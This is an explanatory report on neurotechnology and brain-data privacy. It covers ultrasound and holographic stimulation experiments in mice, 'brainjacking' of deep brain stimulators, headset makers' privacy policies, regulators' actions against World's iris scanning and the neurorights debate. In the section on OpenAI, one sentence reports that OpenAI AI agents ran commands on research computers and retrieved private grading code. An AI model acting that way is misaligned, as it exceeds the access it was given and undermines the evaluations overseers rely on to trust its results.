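The method can create a signal that an animal acts on. In *Ectopic expression of a mechanosensitive channel confers spatiotemporal resolution to ultrasound stimulations*, researchers trained mice to expect water after a flash of light. By the fourth day, 14 mice with a modified MscL channel in the visual cortex licked in anticipation 86% of the time. The next day, the researchers replaced the light with ultrasound aimed at the visual cortex, and the mice licked 69% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. The mice probably perceived something like a flash,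 but they could have learned to react to any noticeable sensation.

Sonogenetics can also reach the brain's reward system. Yu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Sonogenetics for precision medicine*, describe mice in which ultrasound released dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, and produced reward-seeking behaviour. Another review, *The principles and promising future of sonogenetics for precision medicine*, reports that similar stimulation caused both aversive and reward-seeking responses. It is therefore clearer that the stimulation released dopamine than whether the mice found it pleasant or unpleasant, which an attacker would need to know.

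None of this has been tested in the human brain. In October 2026, *Targeted Mechanogenetics to Modulate Specific Deep Neural Circuits* listed tests in cells, worms and rodents, and Yu and colleagues recommend non-human primates as a next step. The Salk Institute (2026) announced in April that a US government agency would provide up to $41.3 million over a maximum of five and a half years to gather the evidence needed for trials in patients. That project will begin with nerves outside the brain.

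A synthetic biologist quoted by Rice says that genes delivered by the most widely used type of virus remain active in neurons "for years". If the technique reaches consumers, another company's device, or a stolen one, might be able to activate those neurons long after a customer has returned the headset.

The cells would also respond to weaker sound. Yu and colleagues cite one version of MscL that opened at 0.044 megapascals in cultured cancer cells, about a seventh of the pressure used in the 26-person depression trial. To open this channel, sound sent through the air would still need pressure swings of about a fifth of an atmosphere at the skin, without counting any loss in the skull. That is far more than an ordinary loudspeaker can produce, so an attacker would still need a device in contact with the head.

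### Steering a mouse with two neurons

The strongest evidence that stimulation can control behaviour comes from the laboratory of Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who also campaigns for neurorights. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained mice to lick for water when they saw stripes moving in one direction, and to hold back when the stripes moved at right angles to it. The mice carried added genes that made their neurons glow when active and fire when a laser hit them. The researchers used one laser to record individual neurons in the visual cortex and another to stimulate them, both through a thinned patch of skull.

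The researchers first identified a group of about 14 neurons that responded together to the "lick" stripes. They then tested six mice in three ways, scoring each by its rate of correct licks minus its rate of wrong ones:

- **Disrupting the group:** when the researchers activated 6 to 13 unrelated neurons while the stripes were on the screen, the score fell from 81.5% to 66.8%.
- **Strengthening the group:** when the stripes were faint, activating two well-connected neurons from the group raised the score from 58.3% to 82.6%.
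- **Replacing the image:** with only a grey screen, activating two such neurons sometimes set off the whole group. The score was then 70.8%, compared with 18.3% when only part of the group became active.

In 虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), a Chinese article about technology companies' interest in brain data, Yuste says that, as far as his team can tell, mice cannot distinguish an implanted image from a real one. He says researchers can operate the mice like puppets, and that they will be able to do in humans tomorrow what they can do in mice today.

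In the published results, stimulation with the grey screen activated the whole group of neurons in only about 5% of attempts. The mice started licking after 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for real stripes. This difference was not statistically significant, but six mice are too few to show that the two experiences were the same. Lead author Luis Carrillo-Reid said the team was "still far from using these methods as treatments for patients", as quoted in Columbia Data Science Institute's *In new study, DSI researchers controlled behavior in a mouse's brain*.

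Later research supports the basic finding. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* describes other mouse experiments in which activating 10 to 30 neurons recruited groups of neurons linked to a learned task. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, a decoder trained only on responses to real images could also classify brain activity that researchers had created with light.

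An ultrasound device could not reproduce these experiments just by using more power. The neurons for "lick" and "don't lick" were mixed together in the same small area, so an ultrasound beam would affect both groups. Sonogenetics would not separate them either, because it selects cells by type, and neurons of the same type can respond to different images. To control behaviour this precisely, Merge would need a way to stimulate individual neurons according to what they represent, which is much harder than exciting a region.

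### Deep brain stimulators and "brainjacking"

Stimulation does not need such precision to affect someone's mood, as evidence from people with implants shows. A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease, and doctors adjust it wirelessly. In 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a woman with Parkinson's disease became deeply depressed within seconds of stimulation through one part of an electrode. Her mood recovered within about 90 seconds after the doctors stopped the stimulation.

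Some patients have also become impulsive or started gambling after receiving a stimulator. The cause is harder to establish in these cases, because some drugs for Parkinson's disease can have the same effect.

In 2016, Laurie Pycroft and colleagues considered what would happen if someone other than a doctor controlled a brain stimulator's settings, which they called "brainjacking". They distinguished blind attacks, which require no knowledge of the patient, from targeted attacks, which use information about the patient's illness and the position of the electrodes. In a blind attack, the intruder might switch off the stimulator or turn it up enough to damage tissue. A targeted attack might cause pain or alter movement, emotions or impulse control.

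Two years later, *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* still described such an attack as hypothetical. It also questioned the assumption that outside control always reduces a patient's autonomy, since the stimulator may give the patient more control over their life. This point is philosophically useful but would do little to reassure a patient whose settings a stranger had changed. Around the same time, the Belgian takeover of an implanted neurostimulator made such an attack more technically credible, though no attack on a patient appears to be publicly documented.

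A blind attack on a Merge device would probably do less harm than one on a medical stimulator, because a healthy user would not lose a treatment if the device stopped working and limits built into the electronics could prevent dangerous power levels. A targeted attack might be easier on Merge's device, because it is meant to read the brain as well as stimulate it. An intruder could stimulate a region, check the recording for a response and adjust the settings. Yuste's team did something similar when it recorded the neurons first and then chose which to activate.

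The company itself could change the stimulation through an ordinary software update. If this altered the mood of a user who trusted the device, they might attribute it to a bad week.

### If the device only reads

The depression trials, Yuste's experiments and the brainjacking analysis all involve stimulation, so they would not apply to a device that could only record. An intruder could still steal that device's data, falsify its output, or use the recordings to choose more persuasive messages. But those messages would reach the user through a screen, and the user could ignore them.

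The probe's design could help keep an ultrasound device read-only. According to Aubry and colleagues, imaging and stimulation use similar pressures. The main differences are that imaging usually uses frequencies of 1 to 10 megahertz and pulses lasting microseconds, while stimulation uses lower frequencies and pulses that can last milliseconds. Software might be able to lengthen the pulses, but it could not make a probe work well at frequencies that don't suit its parts. A probe built only for high frequencies would therefore protect better than a setting that disables stimulation.

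Sonogenetics would weaken that protection. The mice that responded to ultrasound in place of light received it at 15 megahertz, well above the usual range for brain stimulation. If Merge added ultrasound-sensitive channels to a user's neurons, a high-frequency probe might activate them too. Molecular reporters would be meant only to make neural activity visible, but Merge would need to test whether they also make neurons more sensitive to sound. A promise of "read-only" access would have to cover the proteins added to the brain as well as the device.

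## How companies already handle brain and body data

Companies have sold brain-recording headsets to the public for more than a decade, so their terms and conduct can be used to test the warning about data collection and sale. Most of the evidence comes from privacy policies, which set out what a company allows itself to do with the recordings. There is much less evidence of what companies actually do with them.

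### What thirty companies' policies allow

The Norwegian editorial's figure of 29 companies out of 30 comes from *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a report for the Neurorights Foundation by Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024). They searched the internet for products that record neural data and that anyone can order. They left out medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without recording it. They found 30 companies, including Emotiv, NeuroSky and the maker of the Muse headband. From August 2023 they wrote to each company up to three times to ask for any terms missing from its website, and 11 replied.

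Two researchers separately answered the same questions about each company's documents, using answers such as "yes", "no" or "unclear", and copied the text that supported each answer. They consulted a third researcher when they disagreed. The team then compared the results with six data protection standards, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Question about the company's terms | Clear yes | The other companies |
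|---|---|---|
| Can it share personal data with third parties? | 20 | 1 no, 9 unclear |
| Does it sell data? | 2 (implied) | 4 no, 24 silent |
| Can data pass to a new owner if the company is sold or merges? | 12 | 18 silent |
| Can it give data to authorities in response to a legal request? | 17 | 13 without an explicit statement |
| Can users have their data deleted? | 14 | 16 without an explicit right |
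| Can users withdraw consent? | 16 | 14 without an explicit right |
| Does it mention encryption? | 6 | 24 do not |

Genser and colleagues report higher headline figures than these because they count silence as permission. They conclude that 29 of the 30 companies can share data, but nine of the 29 have unclear policies, and eight of those nine published terms only for their websites. They also say that more than 85% of the companies may be able to sell data, but only two of these 26 companies have policies that imply sales. The other 24 do not mention sales. Where the law is weak, those companies may be free to sell recordings, but their silence does not show that they do.

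The editorial also gives a figure of 29 out of 30, but it counts the companies that appear to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits, and it is based on the companies' replies as well as their policies. Later writers have repeated the results loosely. For example, the editorial says only one company restricted resale, although four state that they do not sell data.

Only 13 of the companies studied mention neural data. Many of the others promise to protect "personal" data, by which they seem to mean names, email addresses and payment details. If a company does not count brain recordings as personal, its promises about deletion and sharing may not cover them. OpenBCI, for example, allows itself to disclose information that does not identify the user "without restriction". Emotiv, which a Chilean court ordered to delete a former senator's recordings, keeps EEG data under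 a code instead of a name after a customer closes an account. The 14 companies that offer deletion may therefore delete less than their customers expect.

Genser and colleagues also estimate that a typical device might need only one ten-thousandth of the data it originally collects. They offer this as a rough figure and give no measurements from particular products. If it is close to right, most companies could keep far less data than they do, but only four of the 30 companies describe any effort to limit collection.

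The study examined documents and did not trace where any recording went. Its authors acknowledge this limit and make no claims about the companies' intentions. They also have a stake in the outcome, because Yuste chairs the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for new laws on neurotechnology, and Genser is its outside lawyer. This is a reason to be wary of how they interpret what the policies leave out, but a weaker reason to doubt their counts, because the report quotes many of the policies behind them.

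### What other reviews found

*Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024), a smaller review of 17 brands, reached similar conclusions about a wider range of products. It covered the policies of companies that make BCIs, fitness trackers, and virtual and augmented reality headsets, and looked for any bodily data that could reveal a mental state, including heart rate and eye movements. The review is a separate check, but it is hardly neutral because Ienca and Farahany also want broader legal protection.

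The review shows that a promise not to sell data protects users less than it seems to. Meta, Microsoft and the fitness company WHOOP all state that they do not sell personal data, but they reserve the right to use it to target advertisements, which would let them choose an advertiser's audience without selling the data. Nine of the companies that collect bodily data share it with others in aggregated or de-identified form, and none of the rest clearly rules this out.

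Magic Leap and Apple did better. According to its policy, Magic Leap processes biometric data on its headset by default and never collects it. Apple says it encrypts such data so that even its own employees cannot read it. Large technology companies can therefore sell sensor-filled products without seeing everything the sensors record.

No one appears to have repeated the 30-company study since 2024. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule*, a May 2026 briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, still relied on the study's figures. The firm's lawyers found that consumer contracts rarely use the term "neural data", and they found no major provider that prohibits the use of its device's results in decisions about jobs, insurance or medical care. An employer can still ask to see a focus score that comes with a disclaimer that it is "not a medical diagnosis".

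The market has since grown. In February 2026, NextSense launched earbuds that record EEG and play sounds to deepen sleep. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, counted 271 neurotechnology companies in its own survey. Not all of them sell to consumers, but the 30 policies from 2024 do not cover everything a buyer would find today.

### Headbands at school and at work

*Wearable Brain Devices Will Challenge Our Mental Privacy*, an opinion article in Scientific American, reports that the Chinese company Entertech has gathered millions of raw EEG recordings of brain activity from users around the world. Entertech also collects personal details, location signals and information about the apps and websites people use. This combination worries Ienca and Farahany, though the article does not allege that Entertech has sold the recordings or used them to draw conclusions about users.

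*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) states that consumer devices record millions of people every day and argues that companies may have an incentive to license or sell these datasets, as data brokers do with other personal information. AI strengthens that incentive because developers need large numbers of recordings to train better decoders. However, the argument is not evidence that any company has sold such data.

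According to Genser and colleagues, an investor in BrainCo, which makes headbands that measure brain activity, gave 50 of them to a primary school in eastern China. The school reportedly used them to monitor how well pupils were concentrating. The full data went to the company's server and the teacher, but not to the parents. BrainCo said the headbands were for training concentration, not monitoring it. The school suspended the programme in 2019 after a Wall Street Journal video about it drew more than a million viewers.

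Employers use similar devices for safety. SmartCap sells an EEG headpiece that detects when drivers and factory workers briefly fall asleep. The Scientific American article also says that train conductors on the Beijing–Shanghai line wear brain sensors all day at work, and mentions reports of Chinese employees sent home because of their readings. It gives no source for either claim. Detecting a sleepy driver can save lives, and a safety system could do it without keeping a long record of each worker's brain activity.

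In all these settings, someone other than the wearer chose the device, so the wearer's consent offers little protection. Merge has described everyone as an eventual customer, but has not said whether it would sell to employers or schools.

These cases partly support the warning about collection and sale. Companies collect brain data on a large scale, and many reserve the right to share it. There is no proof that a company has sold identifiable brain recordings, but such a sale would be hard for outsiders to detect.

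### The regulators' case against World

Blania and Herbig have already run a company, Tools for Humanity, that collects sensitive data from the public. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and eyes and converts the iris pattern into a code. The World system compares the code with those of earlier users so that nobody registers twice. World offered many users cryptocurrency in return. Like a brain recording, an iris code comes from the body, and its owner cannot change it after a leak, although it reveals nothing about thoughts.

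Several regulators objected mainly to the payments. Brazil's data protection authority banned them in January 2025 because money could sway people's consent, especially among vulnerable people, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*. In October, the Philippine authority ordered the company to stop all data processing in the country, as Biometric Update's *Philippines privacy authority orders halt to World biometrics processing* reported. Thailand banned the iris scans in November, and its regulator told the company to delete 1.2 million of them, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025).

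Colombia has taken the strongest action against World. Moss (2026) reports in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* that the country's regulator ordered World to close its data operations permanently and delete the iris codes it had collected. The regulator criticised the payments, unclear purposes and inadequate security. It rejected the companies' appeals in June 2026, which made the order final.

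The most detailed public findings come from the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025), which led the investigation for the European Union because World's European subsidiary is in Bavaria, Germany. It reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation, which was then responsible for the data, for storing iris codes as plain text for almost ten months, from July 2023 to May 2024. During that time, an intruder who reached the database could have read the codes without breaking any further encryption.

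The authority also ordered the foundation to delete codes it had collected unlawfully, obtain explicit consent in future and let users erase their data. Penalties for ignoring every order would total €440,000, and the authority reserved the right to impose fines as well. Euronews (2024) reported the decision on 19 December 2024. The orders take effect only once the decision is final, and World has appealed, according to ID Tech.

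### The company's defence and its technical changes

The foundation told the Bavarian authority that iris codes are not personal data because it does not link them to names. It said the system checks only that someone is a unique human being, not who they are. It also argued that relying on consent would defeat the system's purpose, presumably because people could then erase their codes and register again.

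A BCI company could similarly argue that a recording without a name is anonymous, as several headset makers already do, and that its decoder would get worse if users could withdraw their data. The Colombian regulator's answer to the first argument applies well to brain recordings. It said that encrypting data or splitting it into pieces is a legitimate protection, but that the data is not anonymous if the system can still single out an individual.

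World says it stopped storing whole iris codes in May 2024 and began splitting each code into pieces held by separate parties. Their computers can compare a new code with the old ones without reassembling the pieces. The foundation called the deletion of the old codes voluntary. The deletion came two weeks after the authority sent its first draft decision, but preparations for the new system were under way by March, so the draft cannot be the only reason.

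How well splitting a code protects users depends on who holds the pieces. In 2024 the holders included the foundation's own subsidiary. Contracts with the subsidiary and Tools for Humanity set a penalty for recombining the pieces. An outsider who broke into one database would learn little, but users still had to trust related companies to keep their pieces apart.

Damien Kieran, the company's chief privacy officer, responded that the Bavarian ruling concerned practices the company had already abandoned, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*. In a January 2026 letter to Spain's data protection agency, the company said it had since published the Orb's hardware design, given users custody of their biometric data on their own phones and introduced a new version of the splitting method that anonymises data once they leave the Orb.

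Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, had halted World's data collection in March 2024, and a court upheld that decision, as JURIST reported in *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). The AEPD (2026) still had concerns about the new design. It pointed out that custody on "your device" seems in practice to mean custody inside the company's app, over which the company keeps some control. It also said that the iris code might still be biometric data and that the company's documents did not show whether the processing was necessary and proportionate.

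Spain's data regulator warned World's iris scan operator about possible GDPR breaches but did not find that it had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026). The planned reopening in Barcelona did not go ahead that February (MLex, *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says*, 2026). World continues to expand elsewhere, and Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes the identity checks for banks that it launched in October.

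World developed better protections than most headset makers describe, and opened much of the design to outside inspection. But it collected data from large numbers of people before those protections were in place, and regulators in several countries concluded that people had not validly consented. Merge's founders could repeat World's work on protections, its mistakes in collecting data, or both.

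### How OpenAI treats sensitive data

OpenAI is handling more health information. TechInformed, reporting on the Merge investment, noted that OpenAI had recently bought Torch, a health data start-up. In January 2026 OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and fitness apps. It said it would keep these conversations apart from other chats and not use them to train its foundation models. Its default settings have allowed training on ordinary chats from personal accounts, though users can opt out.

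OpenAI could give decoded brain data from a device like Merge's the same protection as health conversations. But if the decoder turned a thought into text and sent it to ChatGPT, as Altman has imagined, OpenAI might receive it as an ordinary message. The stronger protection would then apply only if someone labelled the text as brain data and OpenAI had a policy for such data.

A court order can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. A court could issue a similar order for neural data, but only if the company had received the data.

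OpenAI has had security failures too. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of a small share of subscribers. In July 2026, five of OpenAI's AI agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026). That incident involved research systems, not user data.

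### What Merge could promise

Merge may not act as these companies have. It is a separate company, three of its six co-founders are scientists with no part in World, and its first users will be patients in medical trials, which have stricter rules than a headset maker faces. The industry's record is probably the best guide to what would happen by default, because a company that promises nothing specific can keep recordings, reuse them without names and pass them to a buyer. World's record is more useful for assessing the judgement of particular founders, and OpenAI's for assessing a likely recipient of the decoded text.

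Several specific commitments would give substance to Merge's "privacy preserving" promise:

- Decode brain signals on the user's own device, and keep the raw recordings there unless the user separately agrees to share them.
- Apply every privacy promise to de-identified recordings, to the decoder fitted to each user and to any conclusions about mood or health. Otherwise Merge could honour its policy and still trade in the most revealing data.
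- Publish the terms on which OpenAI can receive data, and bar it from using them for training or advertising without separate consent. These terms should still apply if OpenAI buys Merge, since 12 of the 30 headset companies allow a new owner to take over customers' data.
- Offer no payment or discount in exchange for brain recordings, and forbid employers, schools and insurers from demanding them.
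- Let independent engineers inspect the software and check where the data go, and publish what they find.

The first and last of these would matter most, because outsiders could verify them. A privacy policy is easier to change than a device's design, and only ten of the 30 companies in the 2024 study committed to giving customers meaningful notice of policy changes.

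## What neurorights proposals say and what critics answer

A company can rewrite its privacy policy, so some scholars want "neurorights" that would protect the brain and mind from intrusion, manipulation or unfair use, whatever the policy says. Two lists of these rights have shaped the debate. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four, and Rafael Yuste and his colleagues proposed five.

An example shows what each right would do. A woman wearing a future headset silently asks whether her new medicine could be making her depressed. The device decodes the question, a chatbot answers it, and the company keeps the recording of her brain activity to improve its decoder.

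### Ienca and Andorno's four rights

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno argued that human rights law would have to adapt to brain technology, as it had adapted to genetics.

Ienca and Andorno took the idea of **cognitive liberty** from earlier writers, including the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who defined it as the right to change one's mental states with brain technology and the right to refuse to do so. They use only the second half, which forbids forcing the technology on anyone. The woman chose her headset, so this right would not help her with the recording. It would help if her employer had ordered her to wear the headset. It is less clear whether it would help someone who felt obliged to buy one because all their colleagues had.

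**Mental privacy**, the right that matters most for the recording, would protect people from the unauthorised collection, storage or use of their brain information, including signals they cannot consciously control. Ienca and Andorno argue that ordinary privacy depends on the ability to choose what to disclose, such as whether to put a phone number on a website. Nobody can choose which brain signals to disclose in this way before a device records them. The woman meant to send one question, but the recording might also contain her reaction to the answer or a passing thought about her family. The company would need her authorisation to keep any of it, even on a distant server.

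Ienca and Andorno ask what the limits of consent should be but do not answer the question. If ticking a box counted as authorisation, the right would change little for customers of today's headset makers.

**Mental integrity** already appears in Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Ienca and Andorno think lawyers understand it too narrowly, as a right to mental health care. They would extend it to any act that meets three conditions:

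1. It directly accesses and manipulates signals in the brain.
2. The person has not given informed consent.
3. It causes physical or psychological harm.

Keeping the recording does not meet the first condition. An intruder who stimulated the woman's brain through the headset and deepened her depression would meet all three. The definition works less well for attacks on the decoder. Ienca and Andorno list the hijacking of a brain-controlled wheelchair as a threat to mental integrity, but the hijacker might change only the wheelchair's commands, not the user's brain signals.

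A right to **psychological continuity** would protect a person's identity, and the coherence of their thoughts and choices, from changes that others make without consent. Such a change could violate the right without causing harm. Ienca and Andorno cite a study of deep brain stimulation in which more than half of the patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. They would also apply the right to advertising that people cannot consciously notice, such as the images one marketing company tested, which were shown for less than 30 milliseconds. The company might violate the right if it used the woman's recordings to design images that changed her preferences without her noticing, but an ordinary written answer from the chatbot would not violate it.

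### The five rights of Yuste and his colleagues

Yuste's list began with the Morningside Group, 25 experts he brought together at Columbia University, who published their concerns in *Nature* in 2017. In *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), Yuste, Genser and Herrmann argued for new human rights, writing that the brain is "not just another organ", because it generates all mental activity.

The table lists an early version of the five rights, paraphrased from SharpBrains' *Will these five NeuroRights help harness emerging neurotechnologies for the common good?* (2020), and shows how each right applies to the example.

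| Right | What it would require | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Keep neural data private, and strictly regulate their sale, transfer and use | Strict rules would govern whether the company could keep the recording or pass it to the chatbot's maker |
| Personal identity | Stop technology from disrupting the sense of self, or blurring the line between a person's own thinking and outside input | The device might have to show which words it decoded and which it predicted |
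| Free will | Let people control their own decisions without manipulation by neurotechnology | The chatbot could not use the woman's brain responses to steer her towards a particular medicine |
| Equal access to mental augmentation | Set global guidelines for fair access to enhancement | The company might have to make the headset affordable, but the right would not cover the recording |
| Protection from algorithmic bias | Make countermeasures against bias the norm | The decoder should work about equally well for different groups of people |

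The rights Ienca and Andorno propose mostly limit what others may do to a person. Yuste's last two rights would also require governments or companies to do something, which costs money and raises questions of fairness between people. These two rights can also conflict with mental privacy. A company whose decoder works badly for one group would probably want more recordings from that group to improve it. If the company offered a cheaper headset in return for recordings, more people could afford one, but poorer customers would be asked to give up more privacy.

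*Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechnologies* (2021), by an international coalition of scholars and practitioners, covers much the same concerns as neurorights proposals (identity and agency, privacy, bias and enhancement), but offers recommendations to reduce the harm rather than new rights.

### Whether existing rights are enough

Bublitz supported cognitive liberty but became a leading critic of Yuste's list. He argues that proposals for new rights in the strict legal sense have to meet legal standards, and that none of the five proposed rights meets them. He would rather have governments and courts develop existing law.

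The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and both protect freedom of thought. In a 2025 panel discussion summarised by Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2*, the legal researcher Petra Zandonella said the Convention's privacy rights are already broad enough. Another panellist, Damien Eke, objected that existing rules such as the European Union's data protection regulation do not explicitly address neural data.

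Supporters of neurorights concede part of Zandonella's point. Ienca and Andorno think existing privacy rules could in principle cover decoded brain data. They want an additional right because they think those rules protect only information that has already left a person's head, not the brain activity that produces it. Jared Genser, the lawyer who founded the Neurorights Foundation with Yuste, said on a podcast by EFF, an American digital rights group, that treaties already cover the five concerns "to some extent" but might need further interpretation to cover the rest.

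Supporters of neurorights and their critics both want human rights law to protect the brain. They disagree mainly about whether that requires writing new rights. A new right would be clearer from the start, but many governments would first have to agree on it. Courts can reinterpret existing rights without that agreement, though a suitable case may take years to arrive.

Neither route would give the woman an easy claim against the headset company. The European Convention protects individuals against violations by the state, according to a report for the Council of Europe. So she could not sue a company in the European Court of Human Rights. A human right, old or new, would help her mainly if it led her government to pass and enforce a law that binds companies.

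Official opinion has moved towards the critics. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* suggests that the debate is coming to an end. It says that reports from United Nations, European Parliament, Council of Europe and OECD bodies found no evident need for new rights, and that the Neurorights Foundation has removed a call for new human rights from the mission statement on its website. But in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues call for the European Union to add neurorights to its list of fundamental rights.

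### Whether new rights would weaken old ones

Some critics fear "rights inflation". If campaigners call everything desirable a human right, people may stop taking any human right seriously. Ienca and Andorno accept this danger and suggest testing each proposal. They borrow one set of tests from the philosopher James Nickel. A new right should protect something very important from a common and serious threat, place only justifiable burdens on others, and be feasible in most countries. The lawyer Philip Alston adds that it should not merely repeat existing law and must be precise enough to create identifiable duties.

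Ienca and Andorno say their four rights meet the criteria for new human rights, but their case is stronger on some criteria than on others. They argue that cognitive liberty cannot repeat an existing right because every other freedom depends on it, but freedom of thought has the same fundamental role and is already law. Mental privacy better meets the requirement of precision, since a judge could establish whether a company kept a recording of someone's brain activity without permission. It is harder to show that mental privacy faces a "common and serious threat", because no consumer device can yet read private thoughts. Supporters can answer that companies already collect the recordings.

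The comparison with genetics is also inconclusive. Ienca and Andorno point out that international declarations in 1997 and 2003 responded to genetic testing partly by creating a new right not to know one's genetic information. But the declarations also adapted the old rights to privacy and non-discrimination, so a critic of neurorights could cite them as evidence that adapting old rights works.

A new right could also weaken an old one directly. Freedom of thought is one of the few rights that international law treats as absolute, so a government can never justify violating it. Ienca and Andorno would allow exceptions to mental privacy, and they see initial reasons to permit a brain scan without consent, under a court warrant, when there are reasonable grounds to suspect someone of a serious crime. If judges came to treat brain recordings as a matter of mental privacy alone, governments could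 gain exceptions that freedom of thought does not allow. This concern applies only if freedom of thought would cover the recordings, which courts have had little occasion to decide.

### Whether anyone could enforce "free will"

Philosophers have never agreed on what free will is, or whether people have it. A judge enforcing a right to free will would need a way to separate manipulation from ordinary influence. In the example, the chatbot might recommend a different medicine because the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation. An advertising law could require the company to disclose the payment without a court having to decide whether the woman's will was free.

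The Scientific American essay *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy* extends the objection, arguing that thoughts never come from an isolated mind. Upbringing, schools, colleagues and even online advertisements already shape them, so it is hard to say which decisions are entirely a person's own.

Yuste's group later used narrower wording on its website, which promised people "ultimate control" over their decisions without "unknown manipulation". Under that wording, a judge could investigate whether a company told the woman what it was doing. But it would leave a gap if the device could stimulate her brain, because she might know that it was changing her mood and still find the change hard to resist.

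A right to psychological continuity would also be hard to enforce. People's preferences change all the time, often because someone else wanted them to. The right would be easier to enforce if it covered only brain stimulation and images shown too briefly to see, rather than every influence people don't notice.

### Whether brain data need special treatment

Other critics accept that the danger is real but doubt that the brain should have its own rules. According to the Scientific American essay, the privacy risks of neurotechnology resemble those of everyday online tracking, and a browser history can also reveal highly sensitive information. The essay recommends strengthening privacy law in general.

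The World Economic Forum (2025) wants regulators to protect people from harmful inferences about their mental and health states, whatever data those inferences use. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) made a related argument on behalf of scientists. It favours laws that restrict particular uses of brain data, because such laws would protect basic research.

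These critics are right about the decoded question. The chatbot's maker would have learned just as much about the woman's medicine and mood if she had typed it, so it would make little sense to protect the question only when it came from a headset.

They are less convincing about the recording, because it includes several seconds of brain activity that the woman never chose to send, which a typed question does not. Ienca and Andorno acknowledge that interrogators and polygraphs threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners did. They argue that the new technology differs in degree, because it gets closer to the brain and is more accurate. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a study that put the reliability of brain-scan lie detection at about 90%, but its researchers had links to a company that sold the service.

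Genser makes a different argument for special treatment, that companies may later be able to decode more from recordings they already hold. He told EFF that the maker of the Muse headband says it has downloaded 100 million hours of customers' neural data, of which perhaps 1% can be decoded today. He thinks that in three or four years the company could, in theory, turn old meditation sessions into words. The limits of a headband's sensors make that forecast doubtful, but the company might still draw new conclusions about mood or health from the old recordings.

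Rules that cover only use would therefore take effect rather late. They could forbid an insurer from using the woman's recording, but by then the company might have sold it or an intruder might have copied it. Limits on collection and storage would reduce that risk from the start, though they would also hinder research somewhat. Most recent international advice combines the two kinds of rule.

### Farahany's single right

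Farahany, the law professor who warned about Merge's plans in 2025, prefers one broad right, cognitive liberty, to a list of rights. In her book *The Battle for Your Brain*, she defines it as self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. She would implement it mostly by updating the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

Her version is broader than the one Ienca and Andorno adopted, because it includes the freedom to use brain technology as well as refuse it. Under it, the woman would have a right to buy the headset and ask her question, so a government could not ban such devices without a good reason. She would also have a right to stop the company from monitoring or manipulating her mind without her consent.

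This approach partly avoids rights inflation, since it adds one principle and relies on established law for the details. It also gives the woman's wishes more weight than a simple ban would. Ienca and Andorno object that cognitive liberty is not enough on its own. Their criticism applies to the negative version, which forbids coercion, because someone can secretly intrude on a mind without coercing anyone. Farahany's wider version covers secret monitoring through the updated right to privacy, but the protection depends largely on how courts or lawmakers define that privacy. A single principle can also be as hard to apply as "free will".

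### UNESCO's Recommendation

Chile has amended its constitution and several American states have changed their privacy laws, but no treaty contains either list of neurorights. Three international texts from 2025 and 2026 offer guidance that does not bind companies: a UNESCO Recommendation, a statement by a European ethics group and an OECD paper.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology has the most political weight. UNESCO's member states (194 by its own count) adopted it in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November 2025, and it took effect on 12 November. Smedley (2025), writing for UNESCO's British commission, says it took six years of work. Farahany chaired the drafting group with the French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss. According to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, the group drew on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and the public.

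The Recommendation covers a product's whole life, from design to disposal. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that it is not legally binding, but that private companies are among those it asks to consider its provisions. Its advice on four matters would affect a consumer headset:

- **Consumer products:** governments should prevent commercial misuse, and companies should give buyers clear information.
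- **Consent:** anyone who collects neural data should obtain explicit consent and be open about how they will use the data. The Recommendation also warns against monitoring employees' productivity and advises against non-medical use by children.
- **Manipulation:** CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that it calls for clearer oversight of products that can influence behaviour or foster dependency, with evaluation based on evidence.
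- **AI:** UNESCO linked the work to its earlier recommendation on AI ethics, and will help governments to review their policies in a similar way.

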